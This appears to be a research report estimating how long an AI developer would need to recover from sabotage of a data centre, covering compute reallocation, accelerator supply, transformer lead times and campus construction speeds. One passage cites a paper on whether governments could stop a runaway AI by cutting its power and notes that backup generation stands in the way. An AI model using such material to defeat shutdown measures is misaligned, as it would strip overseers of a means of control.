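All these models are small. A model with 12 billion weights is about 3% of the size of the largest Llama 3, and the links in Google's experiment would be too slow for a trillion-weight model that synchronised every 24 steps. The developer would need faster links or much longer gaps between exchanges, and nobody has publicly tested long gaps at that scale. Larger models have been trained across sites by the conventional method, in which the chips synchronise at every step. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this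 way across several data centres, but the method needs very fast connections that a developer can't improvise after an attack.

Developers have a reason to make training across several sites work whether or not they fear sabotage. Epoch AI projects that, on current trends, the largest run could need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by late 2027, more than twice what OpenAI's Abilene campus holds today. A run that already spans several sites because no single site is large enough will be easier to continue if one site is lost.

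### Losing 40% of the chips

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power, with 50 for serving customers and 50 for research and training, roughly how OpenAI divided its computing in 2025. Its frontier run uses 10 of the research and training units. An attack destroys 40 of the 100 units, about the share of Anthropic's computing that was at its largest campus. The developer then moves half of its surviving serving capacity to research and training.

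| Use | Before | After, if the loss fell evenly | After, if it fell only on research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50 | 15 | 25 |
| Frontier run | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Other research and training | 40 | 35 | 25 |

If the loss is even, each half keeps 30 units, and moving 15 from serving gives research and training 45, or 90% of what it had before. In the worse case, research and training keeps only 10 units, and moving 25 from serving brings it to 35. In both cases the frontier run can return to full speed, provided 10 of the surviving units are on suitable clusters. Customers lose 50% to 70% of their capacity and other research loses 12.5% to 37.5%, so most of the damage is to the developer's income and its later models.

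A larger run would slow down even if the developer stopped all other research to free up computers for it. If the frontier run had been using 40 units, all at the lost site, the developer could give it at most 35. The remaining 60 days of work would then take 69 days, or 76 if spreading the run across different sites and chips wasted a tenth of the computing power.

Restarting would add to those 9 to 16 days. A developer with an up-to-date checkpoint stored elsewhere, and serving chips it already uses for training in the evenings, might resume the run within days. One that has to negotiate for a cluster would probably need a month or more, and longer if it must also port its code.

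## Replacing destroyed accelerators

A developer that can't find enough surviving chips has to buy new ones. A developer that kept its run going by borrowing chips from customers and researchers also has to buy new ones if it wants its old capacity back. Making an accelerator from scratch takes most of a year, but a favoured buyer could receive hundreds of thousands within a few months by getting chips already in production for other buyers.

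### From wafer to rack

An accelerator's processor is made on a silicon wafer, a disc 12 inches across. Most of these wafers come from TSMC, the Taiwanese company with about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do the computing. TSMC builds up the circuits in layers, and the repeated coating, patterning and etching takes roughly three to five months. A finished wafer holds dozens of usable accelerator dies, which still need testing and cutting apart.

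Meanwhile, other factories make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Making and stacking the chips takes around six months.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS, mounts them side by side on a thin layer of wiring so that they work as one unit. Server makers then build the finished accelerators into racks. The most popular Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs along with CPUs and network switches.

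The testing and packaging figures below come from Epoch AI's method for working out when each chip consumed its components. The fabrication and memory times are typical for the industry. The time for the last stage is an assumption, since manufacturers publish no standard figure for it.

| Stage | Usual duration |
|---|---|
| Logic fabrication | 3–5 months |
| Testing and cutting the wafer | 1–4 weeks |
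| HBM production, alongside the logic | About 6 months |
| Packaging, final assembly and testing | 6–10 weeks |
| Server assembly, delivery and installation | 4–8 weeks |

Replacing destroyed accelerators takes about six to ten months if the memory is already in stock, and at least about eight months if the memory also has to be made from scratch.

### What limits output in late 2026

Packaging and memory limited production of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of these chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most of the advanced logic went into phones and other products.

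TSMC's packaging capacity has since grown from 13,000–16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes it will reach 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026, while the market research firm TrendForce (2026) relays a forecast of 120,000–140,000, plus another 50,000–60,000 from outside packaging companies. In that forecast, the shortfall narrows from about 20% of demand in June to 10% by the end of the year. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027.

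The shortage of CoWoS packaging capacity has continued and spread. TSMC's chief executive described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" in July, according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company's two most advanced logic processes were also in short supply by September.

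Memory now looks like the tightest constraint. SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, because new plants are slow to build and the most advanced processes are difficult. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that 14 large customers have signed agreements, typically for five years, that cover more than half of the company's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) reports that SK hynix has sold its output through 2029, counting deals still under negotiation, and that customers have asked for more than twice as much HBM as it can ship. That ratio probably overstates the gap, since buyers tend to ask for more than they need during a shortage. The other two makers, Samsung and Micron, are in a similar position. *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026) reports that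 Samsung has sold its HBM for 2027 and that Micron has presold at least $150 billion of memory.

AI demand is already reducing the supply of memory for ordinary electronics. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available capacity for the two main kinds of memory chip, and it doesn't expect the shortage to ease until the second half of 2028 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). Manufacturers can't use the wafers they assign to HBM to make memory for phones or laptops (IDC, 2025).

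In an emergency, a government could use that trade-off by pressing manufacturers to move logic and memory wafers from phones to accelerators, though this would reduce phone production further. Little packaging capacity could be moved the same way, because AI chips already use nearly all of it, and new packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. In the short run, extra accelerators for one developer would therefore have to come out of another's order.

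### How many accelerators Nvidia ships

Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so outsiders estimate them from revenue. Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In recent years, 80–85% of its data-centre revenue has come from computing hardware and the rest from networking, according to Epoch AI. At 80%, the quarter's computing revenue would be about $86 billion.

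Epoch AI estimates that the B300, Nvidia's main accelerator in late 2025, sells for $38,000 to $49,000. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the newer Vera Rubin generation brought in $20 billion of the quarter's revenue. Vera Rubin GPUs presumably cost more than the B300. If the average price was $48,000, Nvidia sold 1.8 million GPUs in the quarter, or 600,000 a month. Other plausible prices give 500,000 to 750,000 a month.

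Nvidia's chief executive said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China. Nvidia took about three years to sell those 7 million GPUs and now produces roughly that many in a year.

Figures for other makers are poorer. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium 2 from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes. Google has its TPUs made through the chip designer Broadcom and doesn't disclose how many it gets. Packaging reservations give a rough idea of the makers' relative volumes. Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's capacity. Broadcom and AMD had the next-largest reservations. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share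 to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall (Yang 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

### Replacing a gigawatt site

Let N be the number of chips lost, R the maker's output per month and s the share of that output the developer obtains. Then

time = N/(R × s)

A site that draws a gigawatt holds about 400,000 current GPUs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a data centre's total power at roughly twice the rated power of its chips. A Blackwell GPU is rated at 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, so each one needs 2.4 to 2.8 kilowatts of site power, and a gigawatt is enough for 360,000 to 420,000 of them. The computing power of 400,000 is about a million H100-equivalents, close to the estimate for OpenAI's Abilene campus in November 2026. Older fleets provide less computing power for the same electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents,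 Epoch AI finds* gives a worldwide total of over 10 gigawatts for the chips alone. Doubling that to include the rest of each data centre's power gives around 750,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt.

The table shows how long it would take to obtain 400,000 GPUs from Nvidia.

| Share of output obtained | At 500,000 a month | At 600,000 a month | At 750,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 months | 6.7 months | 5.3 months |
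| 30% | 2.7 months | 2.2 months | 1.8 months |
| 100% | 24 days | 20 days | 16 days |

Server assembly, delivery and installation add a month or two to each figure. Growth in output helps most when the wait is long. If output grows continuously at a rate g per month, the formula becomes

time = ln(1 + gN/(Rs))/g

Nvidia's revenue rose 20% in the latest quarter. If output grew that fast, g would be about 0.061, and the wait at a 10% share would fall from 6.7 months to 5.6. Some of the revenue growth may reflect higher prices, so the wait would probably fall by less.

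The replacement time varies by a factor of ten with the share of monthly output the developer obtains, compared with a factor of 1.5 for the uncertainty over the output itself. That share depends on money, contracts and politics. A 30% share would be very large, more than half of what the giant cloud companies receive together. Those companies accounted for $60.1 billion, or about 56%, of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

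Only chips beyond those the developer was already due to receive count towards s. Suppose the developer had been expecting 60,000 GPUs a month for new data centres. Sending them to the destroyed site would fill it in under seven months, but the new data centres would then be 400,000 GPUs short, and later models that needed them would be late.

### Jumping the queue

A developer that needs chips urgently can offer more money or persuade a cloud company to give up its place in the queue. The US government can also help by using the Defense Production Act to require American companies to fill priority orders ahead of their other contracts. Nvidia is an American company and decides who gets its finished chips, so an order could work even though the processors come from Taiwan and most of the memory from Korea. Other customers would object, and the government would have to decide that one developer's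 recovery mattered more than their projects.

Unsold chips can shorten the wait further. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held roughly 700,000 H200 GPUs at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell to Chinese customers once exports were approved. The H200 has about the same peak speed as the H100, so this stockpile could have more than replaced the chips at Anthropic's largest campus at the time. The chips were unsold because of export rules, so a developer can't count on finding another stockpile like it.

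Existing production lines are full, so making 400,000 accelerators without taking any from other customers would require new equipment. Nvidia has already committed $390 billion to its suppliers, up from $279 billion. That would pay for more than three years of production at the latest quarter's cost of sales, about $29 billion, although growing output will use it up sooner. New packaging tools would take most of a year to arrive, and the chips would then need weeks of packaging and assembly. The wait is longer if the shortage is in memory or logic. Epoch AI estimates about two years for a major upgrade of a chip plant and four to five years for a new one.

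Replacing the destroyed accelerators could take the attacked developer a few months, while the industry as a whole might need years to add enough capacity to make up the loss. But the loss would be modest relative to the industry's output, since a gigawatt site holds about as many accelerators as Nvidia produces in 20 days.

### American and Chinese developers

These calculations assume that Nvidia is free to sell to the victim, which is mostly untrue if the victim is a Chinese developer. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia responded with weaker versions that complied with the rules, but the US government then banned those too, the A800 and H800 in October 2023 and the H20 in April 2025. While such sales were legal, China accounted for somewhere between 13% and 19% of Nvidia's data-centre business. In its forecast for the quarter to January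 2027, Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China.

Chinese developers used to be able to get around the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, however, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An American developer that loses a site can look for a deal like Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1. A Chinese developer might now need permission for a similar deal abroad from the US government, which might also be responsible for the attack.

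A Chinese developer's remaining option is domestic chips, and Huawei is the leading Chinese maker. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026, or 50,000 a month. Actual output may differ, and Huawei also makes other models. At the planned rate, a developer that lost 100,000 of these chips would wait two months for replacements if it received all of the output, nearly seven months if it received 30%, and 20 months if it received 10%. An American developer that received 10% of Nvidia's output could replace 100,000 GPUs in less than two months.

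The Chinese chips are also slower. A 910C has roughly three-quarters of the peak speed of an H100, while a current Nvidia GPU has about two and a half times the H100's speed. To match the computing power of a gigawatt American site, a Chinese developer would need about 1.3 million 910Cs, or more than two years of the planned output. Even at a smaller site, each unit of computing power takes far longer to replace in China.

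China's one advantage is that Beijing can more easily order a manufacturer to serve one customer first. A national project there might get close to a 100% share of new chips, which is far-fetched in the United States. But other Chinese developers would go without, and China has fewer new chips to redirect than the United States does.

American developers have the larger supply of accelerators, but much of it passes through Taiwan. If sabotage were part of a wider conflict there, TSMC's output could collapse, and even a large share of what remained would be too little to replace a site's accelerators quickly.

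### How chip plants recover from accidents

Accidents have stopped chip plants before, and the companies' own announcements show how fast production came back.

The earthquake that struck Taiwan on 3 April 2024 was the island's strongest in 25 years. TSMC reported that it had recovered more than 70% of its chipmaking tools within ten hours, and more than 80% at its newest plants. Its most valuable machines, which print the finest patterns, were not damaged. The earthquake ruined some wafers, but the company expected to make up most of the lost production in the same quarter.

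Contamination can be more expensive than an earthquake. In January 2019, a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used to print circuits, ruined many wafers at one TSMC plant. TSMC estimated that it would lose $550 million in revenue that quarter and said it would make up most of the shipments in the next. The tools were undamaged, so the delay came mainly from remaking the wafers.

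Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, had to shut down in February 2021, when a winter storm cut its power. It returned to normal at the end of March, about six weeks later. On 19 March that year, a fire at Renesas, a Japanese maker of chips for cars, damaged more than 20 machines. Renesas restarted production on 17 April but did not regain its earlier output until 24 June, just over three months after the fire. Carmakers and equipment suppliers had sent staff to help because the car industry was already short of chips.

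Epoch AI assumes that about ten weeks pass between finishing a logic wafer and selling the accelerator, so Nvidia could keep shipping for a couple of months after TSMC stopped production. The gap in shipments would last longer than the stoppage if the accident that caused it had also ruined unfinished wafers. A plant that lost every wafer in process and restarted the next day would still have no finished wafers to deliver for three to five months.

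These recoveries all depended on most of the equipment surviving. Renesas needed three months to recover from the loss of a few machines in one part of one plant, with much of an industry helping. Modelled attacks on chip plants, covered in a later section, could destroy far more. Epoch AI estimates that the most advanced tools alone take 12 to 18 months from order to delivery. Engineers must then install them and bring the proportion of working chips back up.

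## Replacing transformers, switchgear and generators

Replacement accelerators are useless until the site has electricity, and an attack that destroys a data centre may also destroy its electrical equipment. Manufacturers quote longer waits for some of this equipment than for chips, often more than two years for a large transformer. But utilities that lost equipment to accidents and attacks have often restored power within hours or weeks by repairing it or routing power around it.

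### From the power line to the chip

Electricity travels long distances at high voltage because that reduces losses in the wires. A large data centre may connect to a line at 230,000 volts, while the processor in an accelerator runs on about one volt. At the edge of the site, large power transformers, which can weigh hundreds of tonnes, reduce the voltage to tens of thousands of volts. Smaller transformers near the buildings reduce it to a few hundred volts, and power supplies in the racks and on the circuit boards lower it to the level the processors need.

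The switchgear between these stages is a set of switches and circuit breakers that directs power around the site and isolates a faulty section before the fault can spread. When the supply fails, batteries keep the computers running for a few minutes while backup generators, usually diesel, start up. The batteries and their electronics are called an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). Some sites also have gas turbines or gas engines that run all the time, alongside the grid or instead of it.

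### Losing the grid but not the equipment

If the grid fails but the site's own equipment is intact, the developer has nothing to replace and may not have to stop training. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) cites two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The paper is about whether the US government could stop a runaway AI by cutting its electricity. Backup power is one of the obstacles it describes, and a saboteur would face the same one.

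Many data centres can switch to backup power at once. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure put a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia out of service, and data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched to their own generators without warning. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, had seen similar transfers of about 1,500 megawatts in July 2024 and February 2025. In all three cases the data centres disconnected themselves, and in July 2026 PJM thought they did so too readily, since the grid had cleared the fault normally. These events show that the switchover works, but not how long a site can run on its generators.

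A better test of endurance came in the summer of 2025, when a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia. The data centres it served ran on backup power for several days, according to the state's environment department, cited in Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*. Sites commonly store enough diesel for a day or two and need deliveries after that. Pollution rules can also limit how long generators run. Virginia allows its dirtier class of generator to run only in emergencies and for no more than 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous running, according to e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*. A government that wanted the training run to continue could waive the limit.

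Some developers don't give their training chips full backup power, because generators for a gigawatt of computers are expensive and an outage delays a run by little more than the time the power is out.

### What manufacturers quote

Most published lead times come from market researchers. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* gives averages from a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025, and Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives the same average for switchgear. For 2026, *Supply chain*, by the construction consultancy Linesight, covers data-centre equipment in the Americas, and Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* covers transformers. The turbine figures come from Bobby Noble, who manages gas-turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body.

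| Equipment | Lead time in 2025 | Lead time in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | 29 months on average | Over 12 months for most, over 24 for the largest | Power Magazine; Rystad Energy |
| Transformer connecting a power plant to the grid | 33 months on average | No comparable average | Power Magazine |
| Switchgear | 10 months on average | Mostly 7–9 months | Wood Mackenzie; Linesight |
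| UPS | No comparable average | Mostly 7–9 months | Linesight |
| Large generator | 23–24 months | 23–24 months | Linesight |
| Smaller gas turbine | No comparable average | 18–36 months | Noble |
| Large gas turbine | No comparable average | Over five years | Noble |

Other estimates for transformers are higher. The chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the largest manufacturer, put the wait at up to 40 months in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). An International Energy Agency survey found waits of up to four years, twice as long as in 2021, according to NS Energy's *Bottlenecks threaten power grid upgrades*. These are maximums, so they don't necessarily contradict Rystad's figures for typical orders. Waits for switchgear vary just as much. According to McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out*, medium-voltage switchgear can take 80 weeks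 in North America, about twice Linesight's usual range.

Waits for transformers have grown quickly. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, treated 120 weeks as the upper extreme. A year later, Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks.

### Why the waits are long

Manufacturers build most large transformers to order. The buyer specifies the voltages, size and other electrical properties, engineers draw up a design, and the factory starts work only once the buyer has approved it. The core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, which magnetises easily in one direction and so wastes little energy. Only one American mill produces this steel, according to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026). Workers skilled in winding and insulating the coils are also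 scarce.

Demand for electrical equipment has grown faster than manufacturing capacity. Wood Mackenzie found that US demand for power transformers had risen 119% since 2019 and estimated a 30% shortfall in supply for 2025. Utilities are replacing old units while data centres, power plants and factories order new ones. A Johns Hopkins University study that Tuddenham describes attributes up to two-thirds of the expected shortage of grid equipment to data centres. *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025* (Penrod, 2026) describes the effect on sales at Hubbell, an American supplier.

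Manufacturers have been slow to expand because earlier booms ended in busts, according to RMI's *Solving the Gridlock*. They are expanding now. Siemens Energy expects to start making large transformers in North Carolina in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy's plant in Virginia should become the country's largest by 2028. But a serious international crisis could undo some of this progress, because states that are sabotaging each other's data centres may well be restricting each other's trade too. In the Johns Hopkins projections, continued high demand leaves the United States almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years, and a trade disruption widens the gap to about 25%.

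Linesight attributes the wait for large generators to demand from AI companies, complex manufacturing and testing, and too few production lines. For gas turbines, Noble points to a shortage of castings, factory space and skilled labour. Worldwide orders rose from 399 turbines in 2024 to 846 in 2025. New suppliers are hard to add quickly because the hottest parts require specialised casting and coatings.

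### How a developer could get equipment sooner

A lead time includes both the time an order waits in the queue and the time the factory needs to design and build the equipment. Money or a government order can shorten the wait much more easily than the factory's work. Fayyaz (2026) says in *24+ Month Lead Times* that large transformers typically took 7 to 14 months before the pandemic, when queues were shorter. Patrick Tarver, a broker interviewed by Power Magazine, says he can still deliver a standard substation transformer within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the drawings. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his figure falls within the range of Rystad's typical orders. If he is right, 15 to 17 of the 29 months in Wood Mackenzie's average are avoidable.

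This is somewhat uncertain, because Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* gives the normal wait before 2020 as 24 to 30 months. Sources may be mixing different sizes of transformer. Jumping the queue might help much less for the largest units.

A developer would have strong reason to pay for priority. Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of the cost of a data centre, but one missing item can halt the project. The 400,000 GPUs at a gigawatt site would cost about $19 billion at $48,000 each. If they last five years, leaving them idle wastes about $320 million a month. A large transformer costs millions of dollars, perhaps a little over $10 million. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, expects manufacturers to deliver first to whoever pays the highest premium.

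The amount of equipment is not a great obstacle either. A gigawatt site needs transformers rated for perhaps 1.5 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) in total, including some spare capacity. One GVA is roughly enough to carry a gigawatt. Rystad expects manufacturers to add nearly 200 GVA of production capacity in 2026, so one site needs less than 1% of the added capacity. Finding units that fit the site is harder. The best candidates are probably transformers that the same developer has ordered for its next campus, if it uses one design for all its sites, but taking them would delay that campus.

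The Defense Production Act would help less with transformers than with GPUs, because the United States imports most of its large transformers and foreign factories would have to cooperate voluntarily.

American utilities also have arrangements to share spares. Members of the Spare Transformer Equipment Program must sell their spares to a fellow member if a terrorist attack disables its substation and the president declares an emergency. Another organisation, Grid Assurance, stores large transformers for utilities that subscribe to it. These schemes could help if the attack destroyed a utility's substation, but they might not cover a substation that belongs to the data centre.

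Spares can be installed quickly when someone has planned for them. In a 2012 trial backed by the Department of Homeland Security, crews trucked specially designed transformers from St Louis to Houston and had them running in less than a week. Utilities also own mobile substations, which have a transformer and switchgear mounted on trailers and can be working within a day or so of arriving. Most can handle only tens of megawatts, so a gigawatt site would need dozens, but a few could power the offices, the storage systems and a small part of the cluster.

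On-site gas generation can replace a lost grid connection, but the quoted lead times are too long for ordering new turbines in an emergency, so the developer would have to rent portable ones or take over someone else's order. Such orders have become more common. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that plan to use on-site power as their main supply. Some developers are choosing gas engines instead of turbines, and *From Backup to Prime Time* (Ross, 2026) describes one in Utah. A site without a suitable gas pipeline may wait longer for the pipeline than for the engines. On-site generation also requires transformers and switchgear to distribute the power, so it does little for a site that has lost its internal electrical equipment.

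### How long real repairs took

The fire at London's North Hyde substation in March 2025 shows that a site can regain power long before a failed transformer is replaced. The first failure came at 23:21 on 20 March, when a transformer disconnected and was then found to be on fire, according to the *North Hyde Review Final Report* by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator. Heathrow Airport lost part of its supply and closed. All four passenger terminals had power again by 10:56 the next morning, less than 12 hours later, and the rest of the airport's network had it by 14:23, according to The Independent's *Power restored to Heathrow terminals seven hours before flights resumed* (2025). The airport drew on other connections to the grid, since nobody could have built a new transformer in that time. Flights resumed at about six in the evening, after staff had checked the safety systems.

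Deliberate attacks on American substations have also had fairly short effects. In April 2013, attackers damaged 17 transformers at a substation in California. The utility, PG&E, rerouted power to avoid a large blackout and finished repairs in 27 days. In December 2022, attacks on two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 45,000 customers without electricity, and Duke Energy restored it within about four days.

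All three recoveries were far faster than the catalogue lead times, but none involved replacing a full set of large transformers with newly made ones. The Californian utility could repair its damaged units, and Heathrow had other ways to get power. A data centre whose only substation burned down might have neither option.

The closest case for data centres is less encouraging. Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates at the start of March 2026, and another landed near a site in Bahrain. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported in May that full recovery could take nearly half a year. That estimate covers more than electrical repairs, because AWS said in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) that the strikes had also caused structural damage and,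 in some cases, water damage from firefighting. Still, it suggests that even a very rich company with a global supply chain can need months to restore a damaged site.

### Whether electrical equipment sets the pace

The answer depends on how the developer gets its transformers. The table gives rough estimates based on the lead times and recoveries above.

| Source of large transformers | Likely wait |
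|---|---|
| A new order that waits its turn | 1–4 years |
| A new order with priority | About 12–14 months, longer for the largest |
| Units nearly finished for another buyer or site | Weeks to a few months |
| Suitable spares | Days to weeks |

A developer that received 10% of Nvidia's output would need eight or nine months to obtain and install 400,000 GPUs. Newly ordered transformers would usually take longer, even if the developer had priority, and would therefore delay the reopening. If the developer could get diverted or spare transformers, the GPUs would probably take longer. Backup generators need not delay the reopening, since a developer in a hurry can run training without them. Switchgear might, because the site can't operate safely without it, but a normal order takes seven to nine months and would arrive at about the same time as the GPUs.

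Large sites have several transformers, and each one that enters service can power part of the cluster, so some of the site can restart before the last one is replaced. A developer whose run needs a quarter of the chips could restart it once a quarter of the electrical capacity was restored, provided the network and cooling for that part also worked.

Chinese developers are better placed to replace electrical equipment than chips. By most estimates, China has more than half of the world's capacity to make transformers, so a developer there that lost a site might restore power long before it could find enough accelerators to use it.

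## How fast large AI data centres are built

Replacement chips and transformers need a building to house them. Elon Musk's xAI set up its first Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, the best-known construction record, but the company started with an empty factory and the cluster was small by today's standards. Large campuses built on bare land have taken 16 to 33 months to switch on their first buildings. Two of them reached a gigawatt, after 25 and 29 months.

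### How Epoch AI dates construction

Those figures come from Epoch AI's database of large AI data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. Its *Methodology* explains how researchers date construction at each site from satellite images, permits and company statements. Low-resolution images, available about every three days, show when crews clear the land and put on roofs. Sharper images show cooling units, generators and substations.

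The number and size of a data centre's cooling units give an estimate of its IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. Multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for sites owned by the giant cloud companies, or about 1.4 for other sites, gives the site's total power, including cooling. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of the IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

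Epoch AI records three milestones. The first is the start of construction, marked by the first visible clearing or building work. The second is first operation, marked by the first sign that the site is drawing power for its computers. Without such a sign, Epoch AI assumes operation began 150 days after the roof was complete, or later if cooling or power equipment was still missing. The third is reaching 1 gigawatt of total power capacity, even if other buildings on the campus are unfinished.

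Estimates of build time depend heavily on the start date used. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates construction of Amazon's New Carlisle campus from September 2024 and reports seven buildings running within seven months. Epoch AI saw crews clearing the land in February 2024 and estimates that the first seven buildings took 16 months.

The dates in the table come from Epoch AI's pages on Colossus 2, Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin and Stargate Abilene. The gigawatt dates are calculated by applying Epoch AI's usual ratios to its IT power estimates. The last column gives the dates Epoch AI forecast in November 2025.

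| Site | Work began | First operation | 1 gigawatt | 1 gigawatt, as forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 (8 months) | June 2026 (15 months) | February 2026 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 (16 months) | March 2026 (25 months) | January 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 (16 months) | November 2026 (29 months) | July 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | October 2025 (30 months) | Not reached | March 2026, borderline |
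| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 (33 months) | Expected in 2028 | Later than 2026 |

New Carlisle was two months late, and Colossus 2 and Abilene were each four months late. Fairwater Atlanta now has all the buildings Epoch AI expects, totalling about 760 megawatts. Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio was due to pass a gigawatt in May 2026, but Epoch AI still puts its IT power at 676 megawatts and doesn't expect the full campus until the third quarter of 2028 (*Meta Prometheus*). These developers had plenty of money and strong reasons to hurry, so a promised date for rebuilding a destroyed site would also deserve some scepticism.

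Some press reports have treated the forecasts as results, including Aigazine's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus II Reaches 1 GW in Just One Year*. That article also gives 8.7 years for Prometheus, counting from 2017, when work began on a conventional data centre at the site. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a more useful range of just over one year to about 3.6 years, based on Epoch AI's early data.

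### From bare land to working chips

Buying land and getting permits mostly happens before the period Epoch AI measures. The data-centre company QTS announced the Georgia campus that now houses Fairwater Atlanta in August 2022 and bought 615 acres for $154 million, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025). Crews began clearing the land eight months after the announcement. The whole stage must have taken more than eight months, because QTS had to choose the site and plan the project before announcing it.

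The later stages overlap, as they did at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. Crews began clearing land for the first two of eight buildings on 31 May 2024. By late June 2025, Building 1 was nearly complete, with its chillers in place. Oracle, which owns the chips, had already begun delivering racks. Epoch AI estimates that the building was fully operational around 26 September. The shell and cooling took about 13 months, and installing roughly 50,000 GPUs took about three more. Building 2 followed in December.

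Power was easy to arrange for those two buildings because a 200-megawatt substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, could supply both. The full campus needed a separate 1-gigawatt substation, which was still unfinished when Building 1 opened and close to completion in January 2026. Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished from above on 24 March, but a month later Oracle indicated in a post that only 200 megawatts were operating. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the researchers pushed back their dates because of this post, and they now estimate that Buildings 3 and 4 started in late May. Oracle had delivered six buildings by 10 September, and the last two probably started around 1 November.

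Turning a roofed building into a working cluster can take many months. Building 11 at New Carlisle had its roof by 10 May 2025, but Epoch AI counts it as operational only from 23 December, more than seven months later. For a Texas campus, Epoch AI allows six months after construction ends to install and test equipment.

Meta has shortened construction by putting chips in large weatherproof tents. The first five conventional buildings at its Ohio campus took two to three years each, and the tents cut the time roughly in half, according to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*. Power then became the obstacle. In August 2026, twelve tents in the north of the campus looked complete but were still not connected to their power plants, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*. Tents would help a developer replace destroyed buildings only if it could power them equally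 quickly.

### What stood at the Colossus sites already

The 122-day figure is roughly right for the work it covers. Epoch AI dates the start of construction at Colossus 1 to 24 April 2024 and counts 100,000 H100 GPUs there by 2 September, 131 days later. But the site already had a large industrial building, last used as an Electrolux factory (Fortune, 2024), so xAI didn't have to pour foundations or put up walls and a roof before starting on the interior.

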